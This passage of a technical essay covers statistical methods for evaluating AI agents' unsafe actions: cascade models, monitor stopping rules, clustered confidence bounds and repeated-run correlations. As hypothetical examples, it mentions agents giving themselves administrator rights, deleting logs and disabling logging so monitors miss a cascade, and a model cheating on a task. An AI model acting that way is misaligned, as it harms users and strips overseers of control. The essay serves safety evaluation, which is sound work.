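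Counts per run are not enough to estimate *b*. In the concentrated result, if the 25 unsafe actions in each affected run came in one unbroken block, another unsafe action immediately followed 48 of the 50, and *b* is about 0.96. If they were scattered at random through the run, another immediately followed only about a quarter of them.

An evaluator who records the order of actions can estimate both hazards by regression, with one row of data per action. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model of this kind to the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode. Agents that reach step 20 without a claim are treated as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened. For unsafe actions, the regression could include a variable for whether the previous action was unsafe. Its coefficient would also reflect differences in risk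 between runs unless the model accounted for them separately.

Some long blocks come from a single unsafe action whose effect persists, not from a cascade. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures how long safety violations by simulated robots last, in steps of a twentieth of a second. Excessive force typically lasted one to four steps. When a robot pushed a nearby object out of place, the violation typically lasted 42 to 47 steps because the object stayed out of place. A reviewer who counted each of those steps as a new unsafe action would estimate a *b* of about 0.98 from a single push. The same counting problem arises when an agent leaves a private file publicly readable for 40 actions.

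### Self-exciting processes

In the geometric cascade, an unsafe action triggers at most one more, and does so immediately. An agent that gives itself administrator rights might instead read private files soon afterwards and delete logs much later, with the first step making both possible. The Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, can represent this. The rate of unsafe actions at time *t* is

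λ(*t*) = λ₀ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ),

where λ₀ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over all earlier unsafe actions, and φ describes how much each one raises the rate and how fast the effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio *r*, the average number of further unsafe actions that each one triggers directly.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of trading on a futures exchange, derives the mean cluster size. A background event triggers *r* others on average, those trigger *r*² more, and so on, so the mean size is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. *Hawkes Processes* (2015) gives another interpretation of *r*, as the share of events that earlier events triggered. Over a long period, the variance of the count is 1/(1 − *r*)² times that of a Poisson process with the same mean.

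| | Geometric, *b* = 0.5 | Hawkes, *r* = 0.5 | Geometric, *b* = 0.9 | Hawkes, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cluster size | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance relative to Poisson | 3 | 4 | 19 | 100 |
| Clusters with a single action | 50% | 61% | 10% | 41% |
| Clusters with 100 or more actions | practically none | practically none | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 57 |

At the same mean cluster size, the Hawkes process has more single events and more very large clusters. With *r* = 0.9, roughly a third of all unsafe actions belong to clusters of 100 or more. A test that happened to contain only small clusters could therefore badly underestimate the total.

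### How the length of a run limits a cascade

These formulas assume that every cluster has time to finish, but the end of a run cuts off any cluster still in progress. In the geometric cascade with *b* = 0.9, if a cluster is equally likely to start at any action, the mean cluster size is 9.1 in 100-action runs and 6.0 in 20-action runs, instead of 10. The variance ratio is 17 and 9.5 respectively, instead of 19. With *b* = 0.99, clusters would average 100 actions if left to finish, but they average 37 in 100-action runs. Mean cluster sizes from short tests will therefore underestimate those in longer deployments.

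The same problem affects the Hawkes process. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) estimates *r* as 1 − √(mean/variance), using the mean and variance of counts in a window of fixed length. This estimate is generally too low for a finite window. In the concentrated result, the variance is 25 times the mean, which gives *r* = 0.8. That value implies clusters of five actions on average, yet both observed clusters had 25. Cut-off clusters may explain part of the mismatch, but two clusters are too few to estimate *r*.

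If *r* is 1 or more, a cluster can continue without limit. In practice the run ends, so the number of unsafe actions depends mostly on how long the agent is allowed to run.

Estimates of *r* can also be too high. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* notes that a fit with a constant background rate overstates *r* when the true background rate varies. The rate would vary within a run if an agent spent the first half reading documentation and the second half changing a live database. A Hawkes model with constant λ₀ would attribute the extra unsafe actions in the second half to earlier unsafe actions.

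Cascades can also spread between agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a Hawkes model for a fleet of agents in which harm at one raises the hazard at others, for example through a shared tool. It treats a shock that hits all agents at once, such as a new attack technique, as a separate process. In such a model, adding agents can make clusters larger. If each incident triggers an average of 0.05 further incidents at every agent, including the one where it occurred, a fleet of ten agents has a branching ratio of 0.5, and clusters average two incidents. With 18 agents, clusters average ten incidents, and with 20 they can grow without limit.

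### Contagion or differences in proneness

Statisticians have known for more than a century that clustered events have two possible explanations. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, analysed accidents among munitions workers. An accident might change a worker's later risk, as catching a disease changes the risk of catching it again, or workers might differ in risk from the start. "No doubt in reality both factors would be involved", Greenwood and Yule wrote. Later authors called the first explanation contagion and the second proneness.

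One of Greenwood and Yule's data sets covers 648 women who worked on six-inch shells for five weeks. Of these, 447 had no accident and 26 had three or more, whereas a Poisson model predicted 406 and 8. Their negative binomial model, which lets the risk vary between workers, fit much better, predicting 442 and 21.

A negative binomial also results if everyone starts with the same risk and each accident adds a fixed amount to it, so the good fit does not show that the women differed in proneness. To match the mean and variance of these counts, each accident would have to add about as much risk as a worker had at the start. The two explanations then predict the same number of women at each accident count.

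It might seem that the order of events would settle the question, but there is a cascade for which it cannot. It is known as the Pólya urn. Put α red balls and β white balls in an urn (fractions are allowed in the mathematics). Draw one at random, then return it with an extra ball of the same colour. Let red stand for an unsafe action. After *y* unsafe actions among the first *t*, the chance that the next is unsafe is

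(α + *y*)/(α + β + *t*).

Each unsafe action raises the chance of another, so the model looks like pure contagion. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the first action is unsafe with probability 5%. If that action is unsafe, the probability that the second is too is 1.05/2, or 52.5%.

The probability of a sequence depends only on its length and how many of its actions are unsafe. One unsafe action followed by two safe ones has probability 0.05 × 0.95/2 × 1.95/3, or 1.54%. Two safe actions followed by an unsafe one have probability 0.95 × 1.95/2 × 0.05/3, which is also 1.54% because the numerators contain the same factors in a different order. In general, a sequence of *m* actions with *y* unsafe ones has probability B(α + *y*, β + *m* − *y*)/B(α, β). The beta-binomial model, in which no action affects another, gives the same probability. In that model, the chance that the next action is unsafe rises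 to 52.5% after a first unsafe action because the first is evidence that the run was dangerous all along. Since the two models give every possible sequence the same probability, no amount of passively collected data can distinguish them.

Most plausible cascades are easier to detect than the urn model, in which every past action counts equally however long ago it happened. If the effect of an unsafe action fades, unsafe actions will bunch together within a run, which would not happen if the risk were fixed for each run. But bunching could also occur because the risk changed during the run for an unrelated reason, such as a refused permission.

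Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) use this third explanation in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. In their model, a conversation has a hidden state that changes over time and determines how likely the next answer is to be right. A wrong answer is evidence of a bad state but does not cause one. They gave Claude and an OpenAI model long series of benchmark questions without clearing the conversation. Allowing several hidden states improved predictions for Claude on reasoning questions and for the OpenAI model on programming questions.

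An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the history. The evaluator continues a task from the same point many times, with an unsafe action planted in the history in half of the runs. The task and the agent are the same in both halves, so any difference in later unsafe actions must come from the planted one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this method but planted arithmetic errors instead of unsafe actions.

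### Correlated failures in software

Software engineers faced the same question before AI agents existed, and most of their reliability models assumed that successive executions of a program fail independently. In *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) let the failure probability depend on whether the previous execution failed. If this probability is *h* after a success and *b* after a failure, the long-run failure rate is *h*/(1 − *b* + *h*), and the correlation between neighbouring outcomes is *b* − *h*.

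Suppose *h* is 0.1% and *b* is 50%. The average is then one failure per 501 executions, but an analyst who took 0.1% as the failure rate and assumed independence would expect one per 1,000. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence is optimistic when failures cluster. That is right if the analyst knows the failure probability after a success. If the analyst instead knows the overall failure rate, clustering makes a long stretch without failures more likely, as in the concentrated result.

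Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, looked for dependence between successive runs of real programs. Indent, which formats C code, failed 27 of 152 tests. Its probability of failure was 41% after a failed test and 13% after a passed one. For the compiler GCC, the probability was 68% after three failures in a row and 4% after three passes.

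This apparent contagion probably arose because the developers had placed similar tests next to each other. When Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill ran the tests in 30 random orders, each test gave the same result as before, and they could no longer detect any dependence between neighbouring tests. The two-state model had described the original sequence for Indent well, even though no failure had caused another.

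Evaluators can shuffle the order of separate agent runs in the same way to check whether files or memories left by one run affect the next. Within a run, each action responds to the results of earlier ones, so evaluators cannot shuffle the actions and need planted histories to study cascades.

### What stopping a run prevents

When cascades are short compared with the run, the expected number of unsafe actions in *n* actions is about *nh*/(1 − *b*), where the first hazard *h* determines how many clusters start and *b* determines how large they grow. Stopping every run at its first unsafe action reduces each cluster to one action. This prevents 90% of unsafe actions when *b* = 0.9, and 48 of the 50 in the concentrated result. The share of affected runs stays at 0.2%, because the first unsafe action in each still happens. In the spread result, stopping would prevent no unsafe actions, because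 each affected run has only one.

An imperfect monitor can still make cascades much shorter. If it detects each unsafe action independently with probability *d* and stops the run at the first detection, the mean cluster size is 1/(1 − *b*(1 − *d*)). With *b* = 0.9, a monitor that misses half of all unsafe actions reduces the mean from 10 to 1.8. The benefit is smaller if the monitor tends to miss every action in the same cascade, for example because the agent has disabled logging.

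How much harm stopping a run prevents also depends on when the harm occurs. *StepSafe* (2026) labels the first action that crosses a safety boundary separately from the first that does irreversible or otherwise real harm, though one action can be both. If an agent first copies a password into a draft email and would send it later, stopping the run at the first unsafe action prevents the leak. If the first unsafe action is to delete the only copy of a database, the data is already lost when the run stops.

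Restarting a stopped task helps if a cascade caused the unsafe actions, but not if the task itself is dangerous. In that case, a system that restarts automatically could replace one run containing 25 unsafe actions with 25 runs containing one each. The developer would need to change the task or the agent's permissions instead.

Evaluators who end every run at the first unsafe action can estimate *h* but have no data on *b*, so they cannot say how much damage would follow if a monitor failed. To estimate *b*, they need to let some runs continue in an isolated environment where the actions can do no real harm.

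## Confidence bounds and sample sizes for clustered data

The usual confidence interval formula fails when an evaluation finds no unsafe actions. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that a standard error of zero does not establish a probability of zero. The evaluator instead needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with observing no unsafe actions at a stated confidence level.

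### The rule of three

Suppose *n* independent runs each have probability *p* of being affected. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n*.

After *n* clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs with an incident is 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run. The 3 comes from rounding up −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996.

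Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) brought the rule of three to medicine in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one of their examples, none of 167 patients had the adverse event, so the true rate could still have been as high as 3/167, or 1.8% (the example is repeated in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, 2002). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in series of more than 30 patients. In smaller series, 3/*n* is a little too high. In a published comment on the 2002 paper, Richard Browne suggested 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is accurate to about 1% from *n* = 3 upwards.

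Under this rule, establishing a low rate takes many runs. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, which is why *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs if all are clean, about 47,000 if one is affected, and about 63,000 if two are. The last two figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which applies the same reasoning to any number of events. All these bounds are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, about 3.7/*n* after *n* clean runs, because such an interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.

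*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies learned by trial and error, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which assumes that the number of failures is binomial. That assumption often fails for the zero rates that AI developers publish. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google counted a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Using any of these counts as *n* in the rule of three would give a bound on the wrong quantity. A published 0% with no denominator gives no bound, and it may be a small positive rate that was rounded down.

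### No affected runs in 1,500 tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,500 tasks 20 times each and finds no unsafe actions in any of the 30,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe runs is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If runs of the same task always have the same outcome, the evaluator has only 1,500 independent observations, and the bound is about 3/1,500, or 20 in 10,000.

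The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. Write *S* for α + β, which equals 1/ICC − 1, and μ for the mean risk. When μ is small, the formula for P(0) implies that the chance of at least one affected run among a task's 20 is about μ*w*, where

*w* = *S* × [1/*S* + 1/(*S* + 1) + … + 1/(*S* + 19)].

One independent run would have a chance of μ, so *w* is the number of independent runs that 20 runs of one task are worth. For an ICC of 0.3:

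- *S* = 1/0.3 − 1 = 2.33
- the sum in brackets is 2.47, so *w* = 5.75
- 1,500 tasks are worth 1,500 × 5.75, or about 8,600 independent runs
- the bound is 3/8,600, or 3.5 in 10,000

To reach 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000/5.75, or about 5,200 tasks. At 20 runs each, that is 104,000 runs.

A shortcut is to use the design effect, which is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 30,000 by 6.7 gives an effective sample size of about 4,500, and so a bound of 6.7 in 10,000. This table repeats both calculations for other values of the ICC.

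| ICC between runs of a task | Bound per 10,000 runs, beta-binomial | Bound per 10,000 runs, design effect | Tasks needed for 1 in 10,000 (20 runs each, beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2,750 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 5,200 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 8,300 |
| 0.7 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 30,000 |

The two methods differ because one averages over affected tasks and the other over affected runs. In the beta-binomial model with an ICC of 0.3, a task with any affected runs has 3.5 of them on average, and dividing 20 by 3.5 gives the 5.75 above. But a randomly picked affected run belongs to a task with 6.7 affected runs on average, since the pick is more likely to come from a task with many of them. The chance of a clean record depends only on how many tasks have any affected run, so it reflects the first average. The design effect reflects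 the second because the variance depends on the squares of the counts.

The bound depends on how risk is distributed across tasks as well as on the ICC. If a few tasks each carry a 30% risk and the rest carry none, the ICC is again 0.3, but the bound is 6.0 in 10,000. If a few tasks always go wrong and account for 30% of all affected runs, while the other 70% are spread thinly over every task, the ICC is still 0.3, but the bound is 1.4 in 10,000. No distribution of risk with this ICC gives a bound above the shortcut's 6.7 in 10,000. An evaluator who trusts an ICC but has no evidence for the beta distribution should therefore report the shortcut's figure.

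The bound of 20 in 10,000 does not require an ICC. The chance that at least one of a task's 20 runs is affected cannot be lower than the chance that a single run is affected, so an upper bound on the first is also an upper bound on the second. This holds however the runs within a task depend on each other, but the tasks must be independent.

### Choosing an ICC after a clean record

A clean record, meaning one with no incidents, can't be used to estimate the ICC, because it fits best with a rate of zero, where the ICC makes no difference. Suppose the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The chance that all 30,000 runs are clean is 0.25% if runs are independent, 18% under the beta-binomial with an ICC of 0.3, and 74% if runs of a task always agree. Strong clustering would explain a clean record at this rate, but a much lower rate with no clustering would explain it just as well.

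Standard software can hide this problem. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, simulated clustered inspections and had to discard every sample without a defect because the ICC could not be estimated from it. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, explain that the effective sample size is undefined when there are zero events. In that case, this US standard uses the plain sample size and sends the estimate to an official for review. For the 1,500 tasks, the plain sample size gives the lowest bound in the table, so the review is essential. An automated evaluation pipeline that used the formula but skipped the review would report every record with no incidents as if its runs were independent.

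The ICC must therefore be estimated from other data, such as incidents that earlier versions of the agent caused on the same tasks, or a pilot on tasks that tempt the agent more strongly. Qiu tested how well this approach works for right and wrong answers. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of three earlier systems to predict how much the spread of scores would widen if the test concentrated on two code repositories, and the median error was 1%. On the mathematics test, predictions from a pilot of six source questions had errors ranging from −38% to +20%, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. A pilot with 15 took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if several evaluations reuse the result.

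An ICC borrowed from another system or benchmark may not hold. On SWE-bench Verified, the ICC varied about tenfold between systems, from 0.007 to 0.073, and Qiu stresses that an ICC applies only to one model on one benchmark. Using an ICC measured on wrong answers for unsafe actions requires a further assumption. When there are too few incidents to estimate the ICC, the evaluator can report a range. In the example, that would be 3.5 in 10,000 if the ICC is 0.3, 8.7 in 10,000 if it is 0.7, and no more than 20 in 10,000 for any ICC. This range would show a developer who needs a rate below 5 in 10,000 that the conclusion depends on the ICC.

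Another option is to run each task only once. Thirty thousand different tasks with one clean run each give a bound of 1 in 10,000 whatever the ICC between runs of the same task, because no two runs share a task. Templates or language models can generate that many tasks, but tasks from one template tend to produce similar results, so the data may then be clustered by template.

### What a clean record says about unsafe actions

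Cascades do not affect the bound on affected runs, because a run is clean only if the agent never takes a first unsafe action. The evaluator can use the same 3/*n* bound whether the agent would stop after one unsafe action or go on to take many more.

A bound on the rate per action does depend on cascades. Suppose each of the 30,000 clean runs has 100 actions. Applying the rule of three to 3 million clean actions gives a bound of 1 in a million. That is right only if an affected run would contain a single unsafe action. With an average of *K* unsafe actions per affected run and independent runs, the bound is

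(1/10,000) × *K*/100, or *K* in a million.

If affected runs had 25 unsafe actions each, as in the concentrated result, the bound would be 25 in a million. We cannot estimate *K* from a record with no unsafe actions, but it cannot exceed 100, the number of actions in a run. The bound that needs no further assumption is therefore 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, the same as the bound for runs. Clustering of runs within tasks raises all of these figures.

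Bounds on single attempts can also mislead when an agent tries repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study dangerous tasks made of milestones that an agent must pass in order. Suppose evaluators start an agent ten times at each of four milestones, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts is at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress after a failure, that 1% bound holds for only 10 attempts.

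The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone stays below its tested limit whatever has happened before, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden condition that makes every attempt succeed when present and fail when absent. If the condition is present in 1% of deployments, the agent has a 1% chance of passing each of two milestones in a fresh test. It would pass both in 1 deployment in 100, whereas multiplying the two chances would give 1 in 10,000.

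### How many runs when incidents do occur

If an agent does act unsafely now and then, the evaluator usually wants an estimate of the rate with a known precision. Let μ be the mean number of unsafe actions per run and φ the dispersion, which is 1/*k* in the negative binomial model. The count in one run has variance μ + φμ², so the mean of *n* independent runs has variance (μ + φμ²)/*n*. Dividing by μ² gives the square of *r*, the standard error relative to the mean. Therefore

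*n* = (1/μ + φ)/*r*².

If the mean is 0.05 incidents per run and the target relative standard error *r* is 20%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±39%, the evaluator needs 20/0.04 = 500 runs without overdispersion. A shape *k* of 0.01 gives a φ of 100 and raises the requirement to 120/0.04 = 3,000 runs. In the concentrated result, a variance of 1.25 implies a φ of 480, so the evaluator needs 500/0.04 = 12,500 runs. If the runs are also clustered within tasks, each figure is multiplied by a design effect for the counts.

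Carrying φ over from a test with a higher incident rate is risky. If incidents become rarer while affected runs still contain 25 unsafe actions each, the variance stays at 25 times the mean, so φ must grow as the mean shrinks. For a mean of 0.001, the formula gives 37,000 runs with the old φ of 480, but 625,000 with the correct φ of 24,000. When cluster size stays the same, the ratio of variance to mean, here 25, is safer to carry over than φ. The required number of runs is this ratio divided by μ*r*².

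At *r* = 20%, this means seeing about 25 separate affected runs if they are all the same size. More are needed if some are much larger than others, because the largest then dominate the total.

### More tasks or more runs per task

For a given number of runs, precision depends on how the evaluator divides them among tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average rate into two parts. With *T* tasks and *m* runs of each,

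variance = τ²/*T* + *q*/(*Tm*),

where τ² is the variance of the true rate between tasks and *q* is the average variance of a single run around its own task's rate. Additional runs of the same tasks reduce only the second part, while additional tasks reduce both. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this formula gave a standard error of 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025.

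In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which provides real numbers for both parts. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between passes through the benchmark. That is the second part for *m* = 1. The usual formula for 500 independent outcomes gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, which leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of tasks. Ten passes would reduce the total only from 2.1 to 1.6 points. One pass through 1,000 such tasks would reduce it to 1.5 points, the limit it would approach if the original 500 were repeated indefinitely.

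Bjarnason and colleagues still recommend several runs per task, which is right for their purpose of telling whether a change has improved an agent on a fixed benchmark. The choice of tasks then matters much less because both versions face the same ones. Miller made a similar calculation for language models that answer questions of evenly spread difficulty. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

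Tasks also cost more than runs, since somebody has to write each one, build its environment and check its grading. If a new task costs *C* times as much as a run, the precision per unit of money is greatest at

*m* = √[*C* × (1 − ICC)/ICC].

Suppose a task costs $200 and a run costs $2, so that *C* is 100. With an ICC of 0.3, about 15 runs per task is best. One run per task would cost 2.5 times as much for the same precision, and 100 runs per task would cost 1.5 times as much. The cost changes little near the optimum, so a rough guess at the ICC is enough. If tasks cost no more than runs, 1 or 2 runs per task is best.

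Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues compared sampling more health workers with sampling more households per worker when checking health workers' records in Rwanda. Inspectors had to tell areas with a 5% error rate from areas with a 25% rate. With an ICC of 0.1, they could check one household for each of 20 workers, or 15 households for each of three. At $500 per worker and $10 per household, the first plan cost $10,200 and the second $1,950. At $300 per worker and $50 per household, the cheapest plans covered four or five workers and cost $3,000. They also found that the number of clusters must be at least the ICC times the sample size needed without clustering, however many observations each cluster contains.

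For zero-incident bounds at very low rates, the beta-binomial model has no such minimum, because even a task with a tiny risk will go wrong if the evaluator repeats it often enough, but the bound falls slowly as runs per task increase. In the 1,500-task example with an ICC of 0.3, going from 20 to 100 runs per task lowers the bound from 3.5 to 2.1 in 10,000. Spreading the same 150,000 runs over 7,500 tasks lowers it to 0.7. If the risk instead lies in a few tasks that each go wrong in 30% of runs, going from 20 to 100 runs per task lowers the bound by less than 0.1% of its value, since 20 runs already reveal nearly every risky task in the sample.

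### Interval methods when few tasks are affected

Miller recommended in 2024 that evaluators use clustered standard errors when questions come in groups. The method starts from the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of outcomes in the same group, the product of their deviations from the overall mean. If outcomes in the same group tend to be similar, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The evaluator does not have to specify an ICC or a distribution, and the method works well when there are many affected groups.

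The cluster bootstrap draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method also requires no model of the clustering, but it can only reshuffle the tasks in the sample. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents with 24 safety tasks and five runs of each, several configurations had no unsafe runs, so the bootstrap interval for each of them was 0% to 0%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% if the 120 runs are independent, but the exact bound is 11.7% if runs of the same task always agree. Most of these agents could barely do the tasks, so the zeros are weak evidence of how they would behave with better tools.

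This table compares the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals for the expected number of affected tasks in an evaluation of the same size. It assumes many tasks, a small share of them affected, and the same number of affected runs in each affected task.

| Affected tasks observed | Clustered standard error | Cluster bootstrap | Exact (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3 | 5.6 |
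| 2 | 4.8 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 17 | 18.4 |

If the true expected number of affected tasks is 3.2, the first two methods give an upper limit that is too low whenever the evaluator sees none or one, which happens in 17% of evaluations instead of the intended 2.5%. The gap narrows as the number of affected tasks grows, and is small at ten. The total number of tasks hardly matters, so an evaluator who sees one affected task in 1,500 has the same problem as an evaluator who sees one in 150.

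In Qiu's tests on real results, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals from ten templates with ten questions each contained the right score 85% of the time on the mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, intervals from two repositories contained it 53% of the time, and intervals from one repository never did, because there was nothing to reshuffle. Qiu then widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect taken from other data, which brought coverage of the average score to between 93% and 98% on these concentrated samples. The correction did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. The chance of at least one incident in 16 runs has the same mathematical form, so the correction cannot be relied on there either.

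In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticised the normal approximation more broadly, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. For clustered questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors also failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian interval based on a beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. Miller's advice is compatible with this criticism for tests with thousands of questions and many failures, but evaluations of rare unsafe actions have few failures even when they are large.

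The Bayesian method had an advantage in these simulations because its prior matched the process that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that its coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal intervals. Their default prior gives α + β an exponential distribution with mean 1, which implies a median ICC of 0.59 and only a 10% chance of an ICC below 0.3. When safety data contain no affected tasks or only one, this prior largely determines the result.

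The upper limit also depends on the prior for the rate. After *n* independent clean runs, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.0/*n*, and the Jeffreys prior, also a common default, gives 1.9/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such disagreements are a reason to use real prior knowledge, and that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when later calculations rely on it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that pessimism compounds when analysts combine rule-of-three bounds. Suppose an evaluator looks for ten kinds of unsafe action and finds none in 30,000 independent runs. Adding the ten separate bounds gives 10 in 10,000, but the bound on the rate of runs with any of the ten is still 1 in 10,000, because no run contained any of them.

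Exact intervals do not collapse to zero width when no incidents are observed, but their basic form assumes independent observations. An evaluator can satisfy that assumption by counting affected tasks, but the resulting bound may be far too high for the rate of affected runs. The health statistics standard instead uses an effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula. With one or two affected tasks, the estimated design effect used to calculate that size depends almost entirely on chance. If two affected runs happen to fall in different tasks, the estimated ICC is close to zero and the interval is about as narrow as for independent runs. Parker and colleagues require a review of any estimate with fewer than 8 degrees of freedom, and the degrees of freedom depend on how many clusters the survey sampled. For rare incidents, the number of affected clusters would be a better trigger for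 review.

With fewer than about ten affected tasks, the most defensible choice is to report both an exact bound on affected tasks, as the worst case, and a beta-binomial bound for a stated range of intraclass correlations. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap become reasonable when more tasks are affected.

### Stopping an evaluation early

All the bounds so far assume that the number of runs, or the stopping rule, is fixed in advance, but evaluators often look at results as they come in and want to stop as soon as the bound is low enough. Suppose a developer requires 30,000 consecutive clean runs and restarts the count after every incident, perhaps after a patch that changed nothing. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes each attempt with probability 5%, so it is certain to pass eventually.

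A sequential plan avoids this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the occasions on which the evaluator may stop. For example, the evaluator could accept a rate below 1 in 10,000 after 36,900 clean independent runs, or after 55,700 runs with at most one affected. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of passing each test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing either. In the clean case, this plan requires about 7,000 more runs than the rule of three. Confidence sequences remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results, but they are wider at any given number of runs.

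No valid procedure can use far fewer runs than the rule of three requires. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, gives a lower bound on the average number of runs that any such procedure needs, even if it can stop early. If an agent never acts unsafely, always certifying that its rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes at least 30,000 independent runs. If its true rate is half that threshold, certifying it 95% of the time takes about 173,000 runs on average, because the evaluator must distinguish 0.5 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 and incidents will occur during testing.

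With clustered data, the evaluator has to apply the sequential plan to whole tasks rather than individual runs, because checking after every run and stopping in the middle of a task would make the sample depend on that task's early results. If the cheapest tasks come first and are also the safest, an early stop leaves the dangerous tasks untested. Fixing a random task order before the first run prevents this.

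## What repeated-run experiments show about variation between tasks

The bounds in the previous section depend on the ICC between runs of the same task. Evaluators have measured it mostly for success, by running a model or agent several times on each task and scoring each run as right or wrong. There is much less data on unsafe behaviour, but one model cheated in every run of one task while cheating in fewer than 1% of runs on a larger set of tasks.

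### Success on repeated runs of the same task

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model wrote five programs per problem under each of two prompts, and the site's judge marked each of the 15,840 programs as a pass or a fail. On average, a model's five programs either all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ICC was 0.74, and the values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

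In the notation of the previous section, extra runs can reduce the variance of an average score by a factor of at most 1 + *q*/τ², which equals 1/ICC. The median of this limit across models was 1.34, so for the median model, repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. For the model with the lowest ICC, it could narrow the interval by at most 23%.

Treating the 495 runs of one model under one prompt as independent gave an interval that was about half the correct width for performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for performance on the 99 problems tested.

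Zhou's models wrote each program in one step. An agent that takes many steps has more chances to diverge between runs, but the results of one such agent still clustered strongly by task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the binomial variance, which implies an ICC of about 0.66.

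The lowest ICC that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA was 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly and had an ICC of 0.629. The study also covers FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents.

| Study | What ran | Tasks × runs | ICC |
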